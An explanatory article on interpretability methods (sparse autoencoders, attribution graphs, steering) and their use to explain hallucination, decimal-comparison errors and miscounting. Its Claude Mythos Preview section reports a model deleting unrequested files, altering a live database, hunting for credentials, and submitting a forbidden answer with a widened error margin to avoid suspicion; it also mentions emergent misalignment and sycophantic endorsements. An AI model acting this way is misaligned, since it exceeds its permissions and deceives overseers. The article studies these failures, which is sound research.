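Neurons, the individual numbers that an MLP computes between its two tables, are hard to match to concepts because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't give each concept its own neuron. Instead, each concept has a direction, a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns overlap.

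Suppose a model has two neurons and three concepts, A, B and C. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron has the same value for B as for C, so it can't distinguish them. To measure how strongly a concept is present, we multiply the activation by the concept's direction, number by number, and add the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so ignoring negative values gives the right answer. If A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the result for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out and the activation is (0, 0). Superposition therefore works only if few concepts occur together, as is the case for most concepts in ordinary text.

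### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on a model's stored activations. It computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here h is an activation from the model, and f is a much longer list with one number for each feature. From f, the autoencoder tries to rebuild the original activation, and ĥ is the result. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises

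‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second, the sparsity penalty, is proportional to the sum of the active features' strengths. Without it, the autoencoder could spread each activation over thousands of features, none of which would have to match a concept. The columns of W₂ must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

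The penalty also makes measured feature strengths too low. If an activation contains a single feature with strength a, training chooses the measured strength f to minimise (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 3 registers as 2.8, and a feature weaker than 0.2 doesn't register. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

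Researchers label a new feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and checking which output tokens it makes more likely. Language models can also write these labels. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained one to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

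It is easy to mislabel a feature. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a feature that responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, although the texts where it was active had suggested that it stood for any sum ending in 5. They could check this because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but nobody can check every case for a feature that seems to be about refusing requests.

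### How an attribution graph is built

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to show this. Each graph maps how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the next token. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it correctly answers "Austin".

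1. **Train a stand-in for the MLPs.** A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation, but doesn't show what an MLP did with it. The researchers instead train a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The training again penalises both errors and active features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token. Putting it in place of the MLPs produces the replacement model.
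2. **Correct it for one prompt.** At every layer and position, the researchers add the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. The researchers also fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the real run. The corrected model must then give the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. **Draw the nodes and edges.** The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from source s to target t has the strength aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of the source and wₛₜ is how much each unit of it adds to the target. A feature's total input is the sum of the edges into it. If a "Texas" feature received 5 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and −2 from an error node, its input would be 4.
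4. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A program estimates each node's influence on the output along every path. If a node supplies half the input to a second node, and that one supplies 40% of the input to the output, the path counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Removing the least influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
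5. **Group and label.** Researchers combine related features by hand, such as several that respond to Texas in different contexts.
6. **Intervene in the original model.** The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers change the features' strengths in Claude itself and compare the effects with those the graph predicts.

The Dallas graph contains both a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a two-step inference and a shortcut operate in parallel. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the intermediate step matters.

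Some agreement between graph and experiment is less informative. The interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on earlier features match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the final output. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which tends to overstate the effect, just as choosing the best of ten input edits would.

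### Invented answers about unfamiliar names

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes up facts. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no record of him. In the graph, sport-related features made Claude more likely to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that are active in almost any conversation with the assistant fed into this group, which suggests that declining to answer is the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the group further.

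When the question was about Michael Jordan, Claude answered "basketball". Features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or inactive. An ordinary attribution graph wouldn't have revealed this suppression, because it shows only active features. Lindsey and colleagues found it by comparing the two prompts, which form a minimal pair, and adding the missing features to the graph.

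They then changed the features directly. The table's two questions about papers concern Josh Batson, one of the researchers, and Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher.

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" features activated | Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" features suppressed | Claude sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" |
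| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" features activated | Claude still didn't decline to answer |
| A paper by Batson | "Known answer" features activated | Claude made up an answer instead of declining |
| A paper by Karpathy | "Known answer" features strongly suppressed | Claude declined instead of making up an answer |

In the last row, Claude failed without steering when it credited Karpathy with a famous image recognition paper he did not write. The proposed explanation is that Karpathy's name activated the "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, so Claude produced a plausible guess even though it could not recall a paper of his.

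The experiments support the general mechanism more strongly than they support this diagnosis. The "known answer" features were only weakly active on the Karpathy question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and the failed test with Jordan's name is further evidence of this. Input edits could test the diagnosis more broadly. If it is right, invented papers should be most common for people whose names are familiar but whose papers Claude can't recall, and less common for people whose names are completely unfamiliar.

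### How often the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, so they don't show what a developer should expect when using the method on a new failure. Ameisen and colleagues describe several ways the method fails.

The most serious limitation is that an attribution graph shows what information moved between positions but not why, because it takes the attention weights as given. For example, Claude correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text following "(b)" that was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how Claude had identified 1945 as the correct year. An attribution graph would also miss the cause if a review classifier failed because attention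 never carried information from "not" to "bad".

Error nodes can also hide the important step. They affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so nothing can be traced back past them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the features for refusing came from.

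Other features are too narrow. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, although many features seemed to mean simply "say 'during'". A mechanism found on one prompt may therefore seem absent on another because a different feature plays the same role there.

Another risk is that the replacement model reaches the same output as the original by a different mechanism. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement model without per-prompt corrections chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, excluding tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. These predictions are accurate enough to suggest experiments, but they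 still need to be tested.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* independently tested the method on how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that favour years later than the starting year, whatever that year is. Goodfire's graph led to features that were most active just before large numbers. But the most influential feature for the answer "18" favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and would raise the score of "62" even when the starting year ended in 90. The graph therefore led to relevant features, but it would have been a mistake to interpret them as "later than the starting year".

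### Comparing good and bad answers to the same prompt

Attribution graphs explain one token in one answer, but developers often want to know why a model sometimes behaves badly and sometimes well on the same prompt. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI uses for this. The method is to sample a model repeatedly, pair a bad answer with a good one, and look for features (also called latents) that made the bad answer more likely.

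Let L be the log-loss of an answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. For feature i at token t of the prompt, the attribution is

δᵢₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, aₜ is the activation at a middle layer, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and gₜ is the gradient of L with respect to aₜ. The result estimates how much L would rise if the feature's strength were set to its average. This is attribution patching, but with an average instead of the activation from a second prompt. It is applied to an autoencoder that typically has two million features.

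Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average and the gradient along its direction is −0.2 for the bad answer. Its attribution is −(−0.2) × 3 = 0.6, so it helped produce that answer. If its attribution for the good answer is −0.1, the difference is 0.7. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this difference over all tokens of the prompt and all pairs of answers, then rank the features by the average.

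Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations aₜ are identical and only the gradients differ. The method therefore identifies what in the model's processing of the prompt favoured the bad answer. It could miss a feature that becomes active only while the model is writing its answer.

They tried the method on two models. The first was trained on inaccurate health information and had begun to behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second. They then tested the 100 top-ranked features for each model by steering, suppressing each feature in the misbehaving model and adding it to a separate model that behaved well.

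For comparison, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misbehaving and well-behaved models, which is how OpenAI had chosen features in earlier work. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. This makes sense because training can change a feature's activity even if that feature doesn't affect the behaviour. Attribution can also rank features using only the misbehaving model.

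The same feature came first in both rankings. It is most active on heated political argument and makes the model more likely to produce words like "outrage" and "screaming", so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing say that this feature causes both failures. The steering figures show only that it *can* cause them in a model that otherwise behaves well. A feature that makes any text more extreme might raise both scores even if it didn't cause the original failures. This feature ranks first, which suggests that it did contribute in the misbehaving models, but the rankings are estimates from gradients.

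### Bible verses and the number 9.11

An early and well-known attempt to explain an error through concepts used neurons instead of autoencoder features. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. In October 2024, the research lab Transluce released Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons are active on a prompt, describes them automatically, and lets the user switch them off. Meng, Huang and colleagues reported in *Monitor* (2024) that neurons linked to Bible verses and dates were active on this question. As a verse or a date, 9.11 comes after 9.8. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons raised Llama's accuracy on such comparisons by 21 percentage points.

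The improvement came from intervening on those neurons, so they contributed to many of the errors. But the explanation that Llama treated decimals as Bible verses depends on the neurons' labels, and labels can vary with who writes them. In Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, one language model labelled a feature from the same Llama model "lists and sequences", while another labelled it as Bible-style verse references. If Transluce's neurons respond to numbered items of all kinds, the error may have little to do with the Bible.

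*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenisation instead. A model often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", then compares the last tokens and treats 9.11 as larger because 11 is greater than 9.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, suggest that models store a number as separate digits rather than as a single quantity. They asked Llama 3 8B to compare whole numbers that differed in only one digit. It got 8% of pairs wrong when they differed in the hundreds and 6% when they differed in the units, even though numbers that differ in the hundreds are much further apart. This fits their hypothesis but doesn't by itself explain the error with decimals, because a model that correctly compared the first digit after the point would choose 9.8.

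A simpler possibility is that a model picks whichever number comes second. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always did this when comparing numbers in different notations. Such a model would answer "9.11" to "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" and seem to misunderstand decimals. Reversing the order of the numbers would show that it was choosing by position.

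*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) is the most direct follow-up on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It reports that the model always compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly in a question-and-answer layout and always compared them correctly in a simpler one. Copying the output of layer 10's attention from the working prompt into the failing one corrected the answer, and copying in the other direction caused the error. Steering eight neurons that had been more active on a failing prompt did not help. Sandoval chose these neurons by a different rule than Transluce used, so this doesn't refute Transluce's result.

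Several things make the paper hard to rely on. The layout that its appendix gives as the working prompt is the same one that the main text says always fails. Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the likeliest token, so 1,000 successful repairs of one prompt count as only one success. The repair failed on the only other pair that produced the error, 10.9 and 10.11. Sandoval also claims that only even-numbered attention heads compare numbers, which is hard to believe because a head's number is just its place in a list.

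The paper's most useful evidence may be its short list of number pairs. In the layout where Llama got 9.8 and 9.11 wrong, it correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 3.4 with 3.25, and 7.85 with 7.9. If it had compared the last tokens, or read the numbers as chapter and verse, it should have got all three wrong. Both of the pairs it got wrong contain ".11". Five pairs are too few to establish the cause of the error, but anyone could easily test hundreds, in both orders and several layouts.

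The cause may also differ between models. The blog post *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs* concludes that Gemma-2-2B-IT represents the right comparison, but that the MLP in its last layer pushes the answer towards "Yes". Ablating about 50 neurons there greatly reduced the errors, although the model still tended to judge decimals by their length.

### Destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

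Developers have since begun using features and steering to examine new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview investigates why early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions while coding, such as deleting files that nobody had asked them to delete or changing a live database in response to a question about it.

Anthropic took real transcripts of such behaviour, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue it many times. In some runs, the researchers steered the model with autoencoder features, or with directions for emotions and personality traits that they had found by comparing activations on contrasting texts.

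Counterintuitively, adding directions for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while adding directions for "frustration", "paranoia", or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" made them less common. This is probably because the calm directions made the model less inclined to write out its reasoning before acting, while the others made it more inclined to do so. Consistent with this explanation, in unsteered runs the calm directions were more active before destructive actions than before the model stopped to reason, and the frustrated and cautious ones were less active.

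Another experiment shows why a feature that is active during bad behaviour can't be assumed to cause it. In one transcript, the model lacked the credentials it needed to submit a code change, and searched the computer's memory for them. A feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, and the model pursued the task by ordinary means. But amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other transcripts, a moderate increase in such a feature made the bad behaviour more common, and a larger increase made it less common. Anthropic attributes this to the features representing both the risky action and disapproval of it.

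Other claims in the system card rest only on readings of the model's features. In one case, the model had been told not to look at certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer it was supposed to work out. The model submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the search was an accident. That may be right, but the researchers report no intervention that tests it, and an autoencoder can miss weak features or lack the relevant one.

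They also used an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. For the same transcript, it produced phrases about avoiding suspicion. Anthropic warns that the verbaliser can make up details, and trusts it mainly when the same idea recurs at many tokens.

Anthropic had less success explaining how training produced the unwanted behaviour. The effect of steering with a given feature often changed during training, so researchers couldn't attribute a change in behaviour to a feature simply becoming more or less active. In some cases, they used a much simpler method: they searched the training data for commands and phrases from the bad transcripts, and found examples that had directly rewarded similar actions.

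## Why do language models miscount, and how well is the answer established?

Counting suits this research because the right answer is never in dispute and lists are easy to edit. Three studies from 2026 combine input edits with analysis of models' internals to explain why models miscount. All three conclude that a model often represents the right count internally even when it gives a wrong answer. The studies used open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, which fail on much shorter lists than the leading models of 2026 do.

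### How far leading models can count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models how many items there were in rows such as "a, a, a, a", without tools such as a code interpreter. They added one item at a time to find the longest row each model could usually count exactly. The median was 50 items. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, Gemini 3.7 Flash 352 and GPT-5.6 Sol 96, and no model got past 627. Retesting the same model can change its result by 20 to 30%, so small differences between models mean little.

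Beyond its counting limit, a model's accuracy collapses within a narrow range of lengths, and its wrong answers follow patterns. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash's answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors. The limit also depends on the separator. One leading model counted up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 with section signs (§).

Reasoning before answering doesn't usually help. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in the counting limit was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They suggest that a model can't link a note such as "40 so far" to a place in the row when every item looks the same.

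### What edits reveal about the errors

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tested five Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on three kinds of space-separated word lists. The first repeated "apple" ten times. The second replaced one "apple" with "banana", and the models had to count the apples. The third had ten different words.

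| Model | Ten apples (right answer 10) | Nine apples and a banana (right answer 9) | Ten different words (right answer 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Each answer in the table counts as one observation, because the models always picked the most likely token. Llama-3.2-3B also miscounted the different words, so its errors aren't limited to repetition.

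Changing the separator between the apples to commas, new lines or vertical bars led Llama-3.2-3B to give the correct answer, 10, but did not help Llama-3.2-1B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Venkatesh reports in one place that commas fix the error and in another that no separator does, so that test needs to be rerun.

Llama-3.2-1B's count depended on what was repeated. It answered 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X", but correctly answered 10 for ten 1s or ten 0s. Venkatesh concludes that the model has learned to associate lists of repeated words, but not digits, with a particular wrong number. However, the model answered 9 for ten 7s, so it miscounts some repeated digits too.

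Llama-3.2-3B's answer of 14 depends on the wording of the question as well as on the list. Venkatesh asked the question in five ways, and only the original wording produced 14. Two others produced 8, and two produced the right answer.

Larger models make a different kind of mistake. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how many items were inside a pair of brackets. The lists had 3 to 15 items and were of five types, including common English words, rare words and random strings. Every model got the same 1,300 prompts, 20 for each combination of type and length.

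In lists of common words, Qwen2.5-32B counted 10 items correctly in all 20 lists, 11 items in only 1 of 20, and 12 items in 15 of 20. It nearly always counted 11 items as 12, and tended to count 15 as 14. The table shows how much the models differ. The even–odd gap is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, across all five types of list. The last column covers common words only.

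| Model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Even–odd gap, in points | Wrong answers that were too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 77% | +36 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | +40 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 93% | +10 | 11% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | +39 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38% | 46% | +24 | 94% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 30% | 45% | +5 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43% | 54% | −24 | 99% |

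Two models from the same family can fail differently. Gemma-2-9B doesn't share the larger Gemma's bias toward even numbers. On longer lists, it tends to give the same number whatever the length, so it gets some odd lengths right by coincidence.

A common explanation for miscounting is that models process text as tokens, which may not match the items they have to count. If having more tokens per item caused the errors, random strings such as "7nyh5" should be the hardest to count. In one of the study's examples, eleven random strings take 49 tokens, while eleven common words take 11. Yet all seven models did better on random strings, by 7 to 24 points. As Ait Hou and colleagues point out, random strings are also easier to tell apart, so the result doesn't rule out every explanation based on tokens.

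Changing the prompt to tell the model to enumerate the items before giving the total removed nearly all the errors. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B were then right 98 to 100% of the time, and OLMo did almost as well. These models can therefore count to 15 if they write the steps down. Different words also give the model something to attach each number to, which Dai and Fan's identical letters do not.

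Counting the letters in a word is harder to explain, because the letters are hidden inside tokens. Datta and colleagues gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the correct answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The basic Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

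Even here, tokens needn't make the task impossible. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives a short proof. If a word consists of the tokens z₁ to zₙ, then

number of r's in the word = (number of r's in z₁) + … + (number of r's in zₙ)

A tokenizer's vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle learn how many r's each token contains and add them up. If the tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", for example, the sum is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Researchers would need to examine a real model's activations to find out whether it does this.

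### Can a probe find the right count?

Each of the three studies trained probes to predict the true count from activations. Venkatesh's probes on Llama-3.2-1B accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the count (R² above 0.99) from the first layer onwards. Ait Hou and colleagues found that when a model answered wrongly, a probe on its last layer still gave the right count 85 to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Datta and colleagues could predict the number of letters from activations at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers, but accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

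It is tempting to conclude that the models "know" the count and fail to say it. But a probe may be picking up something that merely goes along with the count. Venkatesh trained each probe on only 13 prompts, one for each length from 3 to 15. They all used the same template, and every repeated word was one token. If the rest of the prompt takes c tokens and the word appears n times, the length of the prompt is

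T = c + n

Since c never changes, T and n rise together. A probe that reads the length of the prompt, or equivalently the position of its last token, can subtract c and predict n perfectly. Venkatesh tested each probe on a prompt left out of its training, but that prompt follows the same formula, so a probe that relies on length would still pass.

The probe's failure on the embeddings, before the first layer (R² = −0.17), doesn't rule out position either. As *Numeracy in Large Language Models* explains, Llama and most current models bring in position through attention, so a position signal would also be missing from the embeddings and appear after the first layer.

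Two tests missing from Venkatesh's experiments could help show whether a probe trained on lists of apples measures the count or the prompt's length. The first is to replace one of ten apples with a banana, which lowers the right answer to 9 but leaves the length unchanged. If the probe then outputs 9, it is measuring the count, and if it outputs 10, it is probably measuring the length. The second is to add five words to the instructions and see whether the probe's estimate rises by five.

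The probes of Ait Hou and colleagues rest on better evidence. They used 520 lists of common words, 40 for each length, and made several checks:

- When they shuffled the counts before training, the probe was right only about 7% of the time, so it doesn't succeed just by being flexible.
- Always guessing the most frequent true count among a model's errors would be right in 11 to 26% of cases.
- A probe trained to predict the model's own answer was right on only 40 to 76% of the errors, so the true count was easier to read than the wrong answer.
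- When they left one length from 11 to 14 out of the training data, the probe for Qwen2.5-32B still identified more than 70% of the lists of that length.
- A probe trained only on lists of up to 10 items was never right on longer ones. It predicted about 10 for all of them.

The first four results are good evidence against guessing and memorisation. But none of these checks separates the number of items from the number of tokens, because each common word in the study's examples is one token in Qwen's tokenizer. Testing the same probe on random strings would separate them, since 11 random strings take about as many tokens as 49 common words. Ait Hou and colleagues list such a transfer test among their methods for Qwen2.5-32B but do not report its accuracy in their results section.

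Dai and Fan did separate the count from the length of the row, in six newer open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They mixed the item to be counted with other items, so that the count and the length could vary independently. Both could be read from the activations along nearly perpendicular directions, which shows that these models represent the count itself. The models answered only 10 to 48% of these prompts correctly. In three of the six, a probe gave the exact count more often than the model did.

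This doesn't extend to rows beyond a model's limit, on which it fails completely. Dai and Fan couldn't read the exact count for those rows at any place they tested. In early layers, the probe's estimate still rose with the true count, but at most half as fast as it did below the limit. In the last layer, it fell as the count rose. The model seems to have lost the exact number rather than failed to output it.

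Letter counts raise a different problem because the probe, rather than the model, may do the counting. Datta and colleagues see no need for the usual control task, in which a probe has to learn random labels, because they tested their probes on new words. Testing on new words deals with memorisation, but by Boman's sum, a linear probe needs only a rough blend of the word's tokens in the activation to count its letters. The probe can learn how many p's each token contributes and add them up, even if the model never does.

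A simple control would be to ask the model how many a's are in "apple" and apply the probe for p's. If the probe outputs 2 as reliably as when the question is about p's, the activation contains information about the word's spelling, but there is no reason to think it contains the answer to the question.

### Does the model use the count?

A model may also represent the count in a form that has no effect on its answer. Dai and Fan tested this by shifting activations along the probe's direction. Shifting the activation at the end of the prompt left the answer unchanged at essentially every layer they tried, in all six models. Shifting the activations at every item in the row, from the middle layers onwards, changed the answers of three models by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift. Random shifts of the same size had little effect. In these three models, the answer depends on count information spread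 over the items, where a probe at the end of the prompt does not measure it.

Dai and Fan got more direct evidence by copying the activations at the last 8 to 12 items of one row into a row of a different length and having the model continue counting. If these activations hold the running total, the model should carry on from the first row's total. It did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma-4-26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Copying from a row with the same count changed nothing.

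Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, offers a geometric explanation for why a readable count might not affect the answer. A model computes the logit of each digit by multiplying the final activation, number by number, with a stored list for that digit and adding the results. Suppose the activation is h + nu, where n is the count and u is the direction that represents it. The logit of digit d is then

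w_d · (h + nu) = w_d · h + n(w_d · u)

where w_d is the stored list for d. If u is perpendicular to w_d, the last term is zero and the count has no effect on that logit. For the models Garcia tested, the cosine of the angle between the two was at most 0.032 in size, where 0 means perpendicular.

The measured cosines look like chance, as Garcia agrees. In Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, each activation has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016. The measurements therefore show only that counts and digits have no direct link, not that a special barrier separates them. Later layers could still translate the count into a form the output can use.

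Garcia also retrained only the stored lists for the digits 1 to 9. Accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among those nine digits, but it was 0% when the model could write freely. Changing the attention layers worked much better when the model could write freely. The miscounting therefore arises at least partly before the output, in how the model moves the count to the position where it has to answer.

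### Do late layers overwrite the right answer?

Venkatesh and Datta et al. claim more specifically that late layers replace or suppress a correct count. Venkatesh applied the logit lens before and after each part of every layer. In the three models that miscounted ten apples, the wrong number became top-ranked and stayed there 85 to 93% of the way through the network, and an MLP introduced it each time. In Llama-3.2-1B this happened in layer 14, where the top-ranked number changed from 12 to 8.

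The logit lens results do not clearly support Venkatesh's claim that the MLP overwrites a correct count. The top number before the MLP was 12 for every length tested from 8 to 15, so for ten apples the MLP replaced one wrong number with another. Llama-3.2-3B seems to fit the claim better, because the MLP in layer 26 changed the top number from 10 to 14 for ten apples. But the top number before that MLP was also 10 for eleven and twelve apples. A probe can predict the count from these activations, but the logit lens does not show that the model is about to output it.

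Removing the MLPs tests whether they cause the errors. In Llama-3.2-1B, Venkatesh set the output of the layer-14 MLP to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh tried replacing the output of the layer-26 MLP with zero and with an average from lists of different words.

| Words in the list | 1B, normal | 1B, MLP set to zero | 3B, MLP set to zero | 3B, MLP set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
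| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the MLP never produced a right answer, and for the list of eight words it changed the correct answer, 8, to a wrong one. The MLP affects the model's answer on some lists, but these results don't suggest that it was suppressing a correct count.

The averaged MLP in Llama-3.2-3B gives the best evidence for Venkatesh's account. With it, the model counted lists of 8, 9 and 11 words correctly and was off by one for lists of 10, 12 and 15. The researcher inserted the same average every time, so the average can't explain why the answers rose with the length of the list. Information about the length must have reached the output by another route, and the normal MLP was interfering with it. The test covered only six lists and one wording, though, and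 the model gives other answers when the question changes.

The same error in Llama-3.2-3B also disappears when commas separate the words, so the spaces and layer 26 are both possible causes. According to Boman, an intervention that reduces errors shows that the model is sensitive to it, but doesn't identify a unique root cause. Changing the separator also changes the input to layer 26, so the two explanations may well describe different points in one causal chain.

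For letter counting, Datta and colleagues measured suppression with the logit lens, as a gap between two probabilities:

gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the right answer)

Researchers examined about 100 wrong answers from each of two models. In the final layer, the gap grew by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. From this, the researchers conclude that late components suppress the right answer.

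The gap between the wrong answer and the right one can grow without the right answer being suppressed. For example, if both have a probability of 1% in one layer, and the wrong one later has 60% and the right one 30%, the gap has grown by 30 percentage points even though the right answer has become 30 times as likely. Some growth is also guaranteed because the researchers selected cases where the model answered incorrectly, so the wrong answer must end up ahead. To show suppression, they would have to show that the right answer's logit or probability falls, and then that removing the components responsible restores it.

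Their activation patching covered only pairs in which the model already favoured the right answer to the clean prompt. This seriously limits what the patching can explain here, because Qwen2.5-3B answers 1 to almost everything, so the clean prompts it gets right must mostly be ones where the answer is 1. Patching these pairs can show what makes the model favour 1 more strongly for one word than for another, but not why it says 1 for a word that contains the letter three times.

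A better pair of prompts would phrase the same counting question in two ways, one that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong. Both prompts would use the same word, with a true count of 2 or 3. Such pairs may be rare for models that barely beat guessing, but they would address the failure directly.

The patching results are weak. No attention head consistently carried the letter count to the answer. Patching in one head in Qwen2.5-3B made the clean answer less likely, by 10 to 15% of the gap, which Datta and colleagues take as support for late suppression. They say this head is in the final layer, which they call layer 32, but the model has 36 layers.

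Their way of averaging also exaggerates occasional strong effects, because it weights each score by its own size. If a head restores 0.3 of the gap on one prompt and 0.01 on each of nine others, the ordinary average is 0.039, but theirs is

(0.3² + 9 × 0.01²) / (0.3 + 9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.23

A head that matters for one prompt in ten can therefore look important in general.

### A fix that does not transfer

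If the same fault caused the same error in two models, the same repair should work in both. Ait Hou and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B, which all tend to report odd lengths as even numbers. In all three, the logit lens showed that the right digit scored higher than the wrong one in the middle layers but lower near the end. The researchers therefore multiplied the output of one late MLP by −0.5, which reverses its contribution and halves its size.

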